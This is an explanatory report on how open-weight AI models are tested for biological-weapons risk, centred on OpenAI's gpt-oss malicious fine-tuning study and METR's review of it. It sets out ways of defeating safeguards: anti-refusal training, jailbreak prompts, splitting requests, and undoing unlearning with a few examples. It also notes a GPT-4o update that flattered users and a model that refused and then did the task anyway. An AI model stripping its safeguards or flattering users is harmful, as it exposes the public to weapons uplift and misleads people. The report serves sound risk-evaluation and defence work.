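# Biology Tests of Open-Weight AI Models and the Capabilities Others Add After Release

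## What a biology test before release measures, and what changes once weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Some developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon before they publish its weights. A test of this kind, done before or at publication, is called a release-time test. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still act on what it learns after release, but a developer of an open-weight model can act on the test results only until it publishes the weights. Other people may then train the model further, connect it to search engines and laboratory software, or build another model from it, and it is unclear how much the release-time test reveals about the resulting systems.

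### What the developer gives up

A company that runs its own model sees every request. It can screen what users ask and what the model answers, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b that others have downloaded since it published the weights that August. Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

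Running a private copy is not especially hard. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model is a 60.8 GiB file that fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory. Requests to a private copy don't pass through OpenAI, so the company can't monitor them. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it, and they can easily switch off any filter software that came with the model. Hosting sites can take a model down. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant barrier for casual users, though it does little to stop someone who saved the file or finds it reposted.

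Released weights retain what the model learned in training, including a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, can undo that tendency. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the job onerous. A biology test that mostly records refusals is therefore of little use for an open-weight model. The test needs to measure how well the model does when it answers.

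There are still good reasons to publish weights. Bengio and colleagues mention groups that adapt models to minority languages or medical note-taking, users who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers who cannot afford to train a model of this size. They also estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so an ability that first appears in a closed model with filters may soon be available in an open model without them.

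### Three kinds of biology test

Testers use benign proxies, which are harmless tasks that stand for the dangerous skill, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Nobody measures the danger directly by asking volunteers to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that a study of AI help with weapons work, or even publication of its results, might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. It is hard to know how well a proxy represents the dangerous task. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the public literature contains less laboratory guidance on a tightly controlled pathogen than on an everyday laboratory bacterium, but a good deal about the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model that learned from this literature could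 be either worse or better at the dangerous task than at the proxy.

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. Some test knowledge, and others, usually harder, test troubleshooting. For one of these, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had PhD scientists write out 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory, invent three plausible mistakes for each, and describe the failed results. The model has to work out what went wrong. Testers can run a question set on every new model, which is why most of the trend lines in this field come from such sets. But question sets measure little besides the answer itself. Ackerman and colleagues object that existing benchmarks test almost exclusively whether a model is right and rarely whether it is more useful than a search engine. They add that the benchmarks treat skilled and unskilled adversaries alike and ignore the non-biological parts of an attack.

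In an agent task, the model must carry out work on a computer. Testers place it in a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools, keep notes and work in many steps, and they grade the result. ABC-Bench, from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological misuse, has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting them past screening by sellers of synthetic DNA, and programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another test, in which an agent must rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published baseline.

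These tests run entirely in software, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the design in a lab. The score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on nine protein-design tasks in April 2026, the model refused so often that the remaining runs supported few conclusions. In some runs it produced a refusal and then did part or all of the task anyway.

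Only trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers give one group the model, let another use only the internet, and compare how far each gets. Of the three methods, this comes closest to measuring what people worry about, and it is the hardest to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier trials found little or no effect, that their participants were few and perhaps unrepresentative, and that their results quickly became outdated as models improved. A later trial, using models with the relevant safeguards removed, found that they helped substantially on proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon. However, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that a laboratory trial with 153 near-beginners found no significant uplift.

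### The Virology Capabilities Test

Biology test scores need a lot of interpretation, including those from SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical virology: isolating viruses, growing tissue, manipulating genes, and finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio focused on methods that can be used for both medicine and weapons and left out overtly hazardous material, so the VCT is itself a benign proxy.

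The questions are hard even for specialists. Three dozen leading experts, each working on a portion of the test, averaged about 22%. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, records the 2025 result that made the test famous, in which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The newest result, published by SecureBio in December 2026, is about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revision that leaves less room for shortcuts, which is evidence that it doesn't do well only by exploiting the form of the questions.

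These are all closed models, and the 61% comes from a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. SecureBio also excludes refused answers from the score, so it doesn't show how much help an ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra would get. For an open-weight model, this kind of score would be the right one to use, since a determined user can remove refusals. But the score is less reliable when refusals are common. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on a related test about human pathogens, and a high score on the rest may reflect which questions it answered.

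Scores from different publications can be hard to compare. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss uses a virology set that also comes from SecureBio, but it has 350 questions and a human average of 40%, so its scores are not directly comparable with the VCT's. Even for the VCT, the Hindustan Times reported 55% to 61% for the latest models in May 2026, when SecureBio had just measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 and called it the highest score of any model it had tested. Different prompts, settings or subsets of questions might explain the gap. Testers use the term elicitation for the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or extra training, and one should expect it to shift scores by a few points either way.

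The most instructive VCT score may be the 28% that biology novices achieved with help from language models, in a study from the research division of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The novices scored higher than the experts, but only about half as high as the models did alone. People evidently miss much of what the models can provide, by asking the wrong questions or not recognising the right answers. The 28% doesn't measure uplift either, which would require the score of similar novices without a model. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the question of how advances in AI translate into actual risk among the work still ahead.

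### From scores to "High"

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test scores into decisions. A threshold is a level of ability, set in the developer's safety policy, at which the developer must add safeguards or reconsider the release. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold called "High", which a model reaches in biology when it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

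No single test measures whether a model has reached "High", so OpenAI runs several, each aimed at one part of the problem, and compares the results with "indicative thresholds" drawn from human scores. For TroubleshootingBench, the threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. A model can pass one threshold and miss another. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by doing the work, every model in the gpt-oss card beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the testing, weighs the results against each other, and concludes whether the model has reached "High".

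The definition is about novices, but the tests compare models with experts. This assumes that a model that troubleshoots as well as a specialist can replace the specialist a novice lacks. The assumption is plausible enough to act on, but the 28% for assisted novices suggests that models are far from fully replacing a specialist. The comparison could also underestimate a model's usefulness to novices, since a model that falls short of experts on every question set might still be of real help to them.

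Companies have mostly responded to this doubt with caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High" without what it called "definitive evidence", and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the capability threshold. Such caution is fairly easy with a closed model, since the developer can add filters and relax them later. Developers don't have that option with published weights. If an open-weight model might be "High", the developer has to decide whether to publish it at all, and that decision depends heavily on the claim that the model is not "High".

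### At least this much, and no more than this

A test result puts a lower bound on what a model can do, but it can't establish an upper bound. Let *S*(*m*, *c*) be the score of a model *m* under conditions *c*, which include the prompt, the tools, the time allowed for reasoning and the number of attempts. A tester chooses some conditions *c*₀ and observes *S*(*m*, *c*₀), which proves that the model can score at least that high. An upper bound would require *S*(*m*′, *c*) to stay below the threshold for all conditions *c* that anyone will ever devise, and for every model *m*′ that anyone makes from *m*. No number of failures can establish this, because a capable model can also fail when it gets a poor prompt or lacks a tool.

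Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, OpenAI found that the same gpt-oss-120b weights scored 5.2% with low reasoning effort, 14.9% with high effort, and 19.0% with high effort and tools. On a set of graduate-level science questions, tools raised the score only from 80.1% to 80.9%, so testers cannot account for better conditions by adding a fixed margin to a score.

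The biology section of OpenAI's own document describes conditions "designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model", but its hacking section warns that results "likely represent lower bounds", since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. That reason is not specific to hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute gave a similar caveat about its 2026 hacking tests of open models. The institute had not tuned the models for the tests, so the results may slightly understate what they can do at their best.

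Testers can try harder to elicit a model's capabilities, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological harm before release. Such a test estimates how far an attacker with the same methods, data and budget would get. It is much more informative than a test of the unmodified model, but it still depends on the methods that the testers knew of and had time to try. People who download a model can work on it for as long as they like, but testers often have little time. For its assessment of GPT-5.5, a closed model, SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model.

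After an open-weight model is released, others can add to its capabilities in several ways. Someone may fine-tune it on material from a specialised field, which changes its weights. Retrieval leaves the weights alone and gives the model documents found by search while it answers, so it can use facts it hasn't learned. Tools let it run code or operate other software, including AI models built for biology, and a scaffold lets it carry out many such steps in sequence and check its own work. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, and anyone who has the weights can use many of them.

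In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of another. The new model need not contain any of the parameters that the testers examined. The same is true of a successor trained from scratch with the old model's help. A test of the original model at release is at most indirect evidence about either one.

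## Testing a model by fine-tuning it for harm before release: the gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested those copies as well as the ordinary version. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning. Their study is the most developed published attempt to find out, before release, what capabilities others could add to an open-weight model.

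Developers had often estimated the harm an open model could do by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They wanted to know how far stronger elicitation could raise gpt-oss's scores, and whether the result would be more capable than models already available. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left it out of the fine-tuning because gpt-oss was not close to "High" in that category and they doubted that some extra training would change that.

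### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The estimate depends on the assumed attacker. Wallace and colleagues assume someone with technical expertise and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The attacker can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure computing budget (in US dollars). They can do a lot of additional training but lack the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

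The budget is closer to the cost of building such a model than one might expect. OpenAI reports in the model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that is $4.2 million, which, like the budget, is a seven-figure sum. It leaves out salaries, data and earlier failed experiments, so it was probably still reasonable in 2025 to assume that the attacker could not build a model from scratch, though more for lack of expertise than for lack of money.

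OpenAI simulated an attacker using its own reinforcement learning methods, which it calls "field-leading". Most real attackers would presumably achieve less with the same budget. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise expect well-resourced actors to pose most of this risk at the frontier, because the largest open models need a lot of hardware and skill to run and fine-tune.

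However, the person who misuses a model need not be the one who modified it. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data. But a novice could use a model that someone else had modified and posted, and Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified copy can reach many users. It therefore makes sense to test what an expert could turn the model into, even when the concern is misuse by novices.

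### Ending refusals and adding skill

In one of its two training methods, anti-refusal training, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. So an attacker who removes a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it less capable.

The biology training was meant to add ability. OpenAI had earlier found that web access substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk, so the researchers trained gpt-oss to search and read web pages while it reasoned. They also trained it on biology questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they made more training material for that task.

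Wallace and colleagues did not publish the fine-tuned weights, and they describe the training only in outline. They considered whether even an outline might help attackers and decided that the benefit of being open about the method outweighed the risk.

### The biology tests and their human baselines

OpenAI ran four of its own biology tests on the fine-tuned model. One was a set of long-form questions that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The model must give detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another language model grades them against a rubric. For ProtocolQA, the testers put a serious mistake into a published laboratory protocol, describe the resulting problem, and ask how to fix it. The other two tests were TroubleshootingBench and the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge.

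| Test | Human baseline | gpt-oss-120b after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts, approximate) | Above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' consensus answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 42% (median expert); 54% (see below) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, 52 protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the baseline |

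The ProtocolQA baselines come from 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI's two documents define the 54% baseline differently. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th-percentile expert's score, but in the model card it is the experts' consensus. The model fell short of 54% under either definition, but the difference would matter in judging whether a model that scored close to 54% had matched one good expert or a whole panel.

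Only the long-form questions drew many refusals. The released version of gpt-oss always declined to answer them and so scored about 0%, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

### The fine-tuned model against its rivals

The most important comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High". The researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse. It represents what an attacker might get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look innocent. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests.

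The researchers also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, though often by very little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1 on ProtocolQA, and on the long-form questions the differences between all four were too small to distinguish from noise. On TroubleshootingBench it was significantly better than the other three, but so was gpt-oss before the biology training, so malicious fine-tuning can't explain that lead.

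SecureBio ran four further sets of questions: one on human pathogens, one on molecular biology methods, one on biology that only a few specialists know, and 101 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that need no images. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also gave the model design problems and agent tasks and questioned it by hand. According to OpenAI's summary of these results, the model generally did better than R1 but was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth. OpenAI adds that the software connecting R1 to the web made that comparison somewhat uncertain. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, but OpenAI's own follow-up found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss.

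The comparison with other open models was unequal because OpenAI did not fine-tune them and, on its own tests, ran them without browsing. It used jailbreak prompts, rather than training, to get past their refusals. As a partial check, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to combine R1 with web search. With the same training, the other models would probably have scored higher, reducing or eliminating gpt-oss's lead.

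Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The unequal treatment makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more secure, because gpt-oss barely stood out even with an advantage. The comparison is less reassuring about absolute risk, which is the total. If the other open models have untapped abilities too, the general level of danger may be higher than any of these scores suggest.

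### Where the improvement came from

The biology scores rose substantially during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals, which let the model use knowledge it already had, and to the browsing tool, which gave it access to knowledge on the web. The specialised training contributed less. Even after training on protocols with deliberate mistakes, the model could not match experts at finding such mistakes.

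The hacking half of the study supports this explanation. The researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, and its scores hardly changed. The original gpt-oss had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The trained model didn't try it in 74% of attempts, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

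One reason for the limited gains is that gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before it was fine-tuned for harm. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected improvements in specific skills but no dramatic change overall. An attacker would have more room to improve a model released with much less of this training, so the small effect on gpt-oss is weak evidence about what fine-tuning would do to such a model.

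The researchers also tried using more computing power per answer by having the model answer every tacit-knowledge question many times and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the score. On average, a single attempt at the test scores the mean of the model's probabilities of answering each question correctly. With many votes, the score approaches the share of questions for which the right answer is the model's most common one. Voting therefore helps a model that is usually right but unreliable, but it cannot supply facts the model doesn't know. The lack of improvement is what one would expect if most of the errors came from missing knowledge.

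Repeated attempts are more useful to an attacker who can tell which one succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. A hacker can sometimes check an attempt in seconds, but someone following a biology protocol may need days and a supply of materials to discover that the answer was wrong. The quality of the first answer therefore probably matters more in biology.

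### What the training left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small and didn't cover all the relevant skills. They used simple scaffolds with basic tools, although earlier work in hacking had found that models can perform better with scaffolds that let an agent track its progress and delegate to other agents. They say specialist software and combinations of several models might also help.

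The researchers also did no additional pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of that text for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets, and an attacker might try to put such material back. To see how much the missing data mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. After anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology.

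If halving the data made no difference, an attacker probably couldn't gain much by restoring the other half, as Wallace and colleagues cautiously suggest. But then the reduction also did little to protect anyone. The comparison is also weak evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed entirely. Wallace and colleagues note among their limitations that restoring these could bring further gains, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, but they didn't test this.

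Some scores have confidence intervals several points wide, so the one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means little. Scores may also miss differences that matter to a user, such as how often a model makes things up. In a test of short factual questions without web access, gpt-oss-120b got 78% wrong and o4-mini got 75% wrong. A novice who can't spot the mistakes could get less help from such a model than its biology scores suggest, though browsing should reduce the mistakes.

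Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offer, without significantly advancing the frontier. They consider the marginal risk small but warn that a series of such small additions could add up to a dangerous level.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

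METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. Recommendations had to be ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft.

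Even so, the review improved the study. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and retested all the models. It also added training data on faulty protocols and built TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model can't have seen online. These changes all concern protocol debugging, and the conclusion about "High" depends largely on that skill.

OpenAI rejected three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. The first was to let the model produce several candidate answers and pick the best in all the evaluations. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little from the rest. The second was to measure what someone could do with a closed and an open model together, using the open one wherever the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse its benign proxies, so the test would reveal little. That is true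 of the proxies, but a closed model would presumably refuse much more often in a real attempt to make a weapon, which is where an open model would be most useful as a supplement. The third, discussed below, was to stop using ProtocolQA in the decision about "High".

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for calling a model "High". It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which human baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that the decision is "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI applied those thresholds when it concluded that the model was below "High".

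METR says in a footnote that OpenAI had not asked it to consider what would happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker increased the model's capabilities, whether on purpose or by accident. This is the most important limit for an open-weight model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The threat model did not cover this case, although the start-up would have a good commercial reason to pay for the retraining, and an attacker could then start from the improved model for free. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and one starting model, but a real attacker may be able to add their own budget to what legitimate users have already spent.

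### How far below "High"?

OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss is below "High" rests partly on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the threshold. Fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scores lower than o3. But o3 was itself close to the threshold. According to METR, it had exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR therefore paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, and a proposal to drop the test because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly became very important. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured quite the same thing. TroubleshootingBench has since given OpenAI some support, because o3 scores below the experts on that test too.

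So the case depends on protocol debugging. That is a reasonable choice because experiments often fail, and a novice who can't find out why is stuck. But nobody has established how good at debugging a model must be before it gives a novice meaningful help.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought this left considerable doubt. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as "High" at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He considered the evaluations reasonable and thought they showed fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models. But he thought they did not rule out that models at this level meet the threshold, and that OpenAI had put only low or moderate effort into elicitation.

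These are one person's guesses. Suppose that gpt-oss can only be "High" if o3 is too, which seems roughly right given their scores. Then the chance that gpt-oss is "High" is 0.25/0.35, or about 71%, if o3 is "High", and zero if OpenAI was right that o3 isn't. On this assumption, Greenblatt's doubt about gpt-oss depends entirely on doubt about o3. More fine-tuning of gpt-oss wouldn't do much to resolve that doubt, which would require knowing where the threshold is and how much models like o3 help actual novices.

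Greenblatt tentatively supported the release anyway. He guessed that it might lead to around 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but that it would still prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run. Some people who replied thought the danger was smaller. One argued that gpt-oss did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones and made too many things up to be much use. Another, with laboratory experience, pointed out that written tests can't measure manual skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample.

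### Before and after gpt-oss

Testing of this kind was rare before gpt-oss. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argued that developers underestimate their models' risks when they don't train and test versions specialised in a dangerous skill. He found that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and that its public reports offered limited evidence that it had done so. One commenter, who had worked on early tests of dangerous capabilities in 2022, recalled saying that the effort would be worse than useless unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it, and that colleagues had agreed but settled for weaker methods in the meantime.

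Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people later build better scaffolds around it. Adler largely accepted this, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those. The gpt-oss study answers Adler's complaint for one model, at least in biology and hacking, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection.

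Later releases that repeated the exercise are hard to find. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They also criticise OpenAI for judging the model by its internal framework, without outside oversight, and for comparing it with a field that keeps changing.

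Meta deliberately excluded malicious fine-tuning from its assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is almost the opposite of OpenAI's assumption, and it seems hard to defend for a model that experts can modify and share with everyone else.

Meta's later releases give little indication that it changed its approach. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces the model card for a small open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. The card reports a score of 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43.5% for Gemma 4 and 33.7% for Qwen 3.6, both of similar size, and 48.0% for the larger Kimi K3. Meta reasons that Muse Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so it is unlikely to enable new threats. The card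 describes no malicious fine-tuning, which is perhaps understandable for a small model that others have already surpassed.

OpenAI reassured people by saying that its model falls short of o3. That argument would be harder to make for the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 scored 48.0%, higher than the 43.8% that o3 scored on the same benchmark in 2025, though the two tests may have used different settings.

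In October 2026 Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because others can modify open-weight models, and that the model met the company's release criteria. The article does not report whether Meta also tested what the model could do after someone removed that training and taught it more biology.

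Practical reasons may explain why the method has not spread. It requires specialised data, biosecurity expertise and infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning, and a smaller developer might not have all of these. A company that runs the test may also get results that make it hard to go ahead with a release it has been planning for months. Still, Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their framework is a non-binding recommendation, but Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models and would have to carry out such tests itself.

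## Fine-tuning by others after release

Fine-tuning an open-weight model after release can have three different effects. It can stop the model from refusing, so that it gives answers it could already produce. It can restore knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data or suppressed later. It can also add skills the model never had. A single training run may have all three effects, but a test at release can predict some of them much better than others.

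Removing a model's refusals can increase its correct help with dangerous requests only up to a limit, which testers can estimate before release. If the model complies with a share *c* of dangerous requests, and a share *a* of its answers are right, it gives correct help in *c* × *a* of cases. Removing refusals raises *c* to at most 1, so the share of cases with correct help cannot exceed *a*. Testers can estimate *a* by asking harmless questions on related subjects, which the model rarely refuses, or by testing a private copy that no longer refuses. Restoring knowledge and adding skill raise *a* itself, by an amount that depends on data and methods the testers may not have.

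### How much refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use this product to compare models with and without their safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap. They measured it for Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

To measure compliance, they asked 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. To measure accuracy, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to weapons. They counted the option to which the tested model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score.

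Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy was nearly the same with or without safeguards, at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. If both of these models complied 95% of the time, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

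For most of the original models, the product was below 0.05 regardless of size, because the larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer that tested only the original versions would see almost no difference in danger between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

The product is a crude measure, though. Random guessing gets a quarter of the WMDP questions right, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A small model that scores 55% may know very little, so the relative difference between small and large models is probably greater than the products suggest. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case the product overestimates the danger.

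Fine-tuning also made the Llama models worse at answering harmless trivia questions. A grading model typically rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower, although the drop was smaller for larger models. Another technique ended refusals with almost no loss of quality, so an attacker can avoid this drop.

Someone can also remove a model's refusals without meaning to. Dombrowski and colleagues include the case of a company that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose, weakens its refusals by accident, and then publishes the new version.

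### Suppressed knowledge

Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

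These models still had knowledge they seemed to lack. Two of the methods had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. For each of the other six, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 percentage points by fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, in at most 16 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. After the most effective modification, the six models scored between 57% and 71%.

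So few examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to such a broad test. The model must have kept most of the knowledge, and fine-tuning made it accessible again. The speed at which an ability returns is therefore useful evidence of whether the ability was ever gone. Developers can check this before release at very little expense, so a release-time test misses suppressed knowledge only if the testers don't look for it.

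Claims that a safeguard resists fine-tuning warrant caution. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose such safeguards often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Those that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model considerably worse at everything else.

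### Knowledge the model never learned

Filtering the training data should be harder to undo, because the model never learns the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used a strict filter that removed every document with several terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage.

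Since simple tricks work so well on WMDP, they also built harder versions of its biology test. One version required the model to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On unrelated subjects, these models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added to already trained models for comparison.

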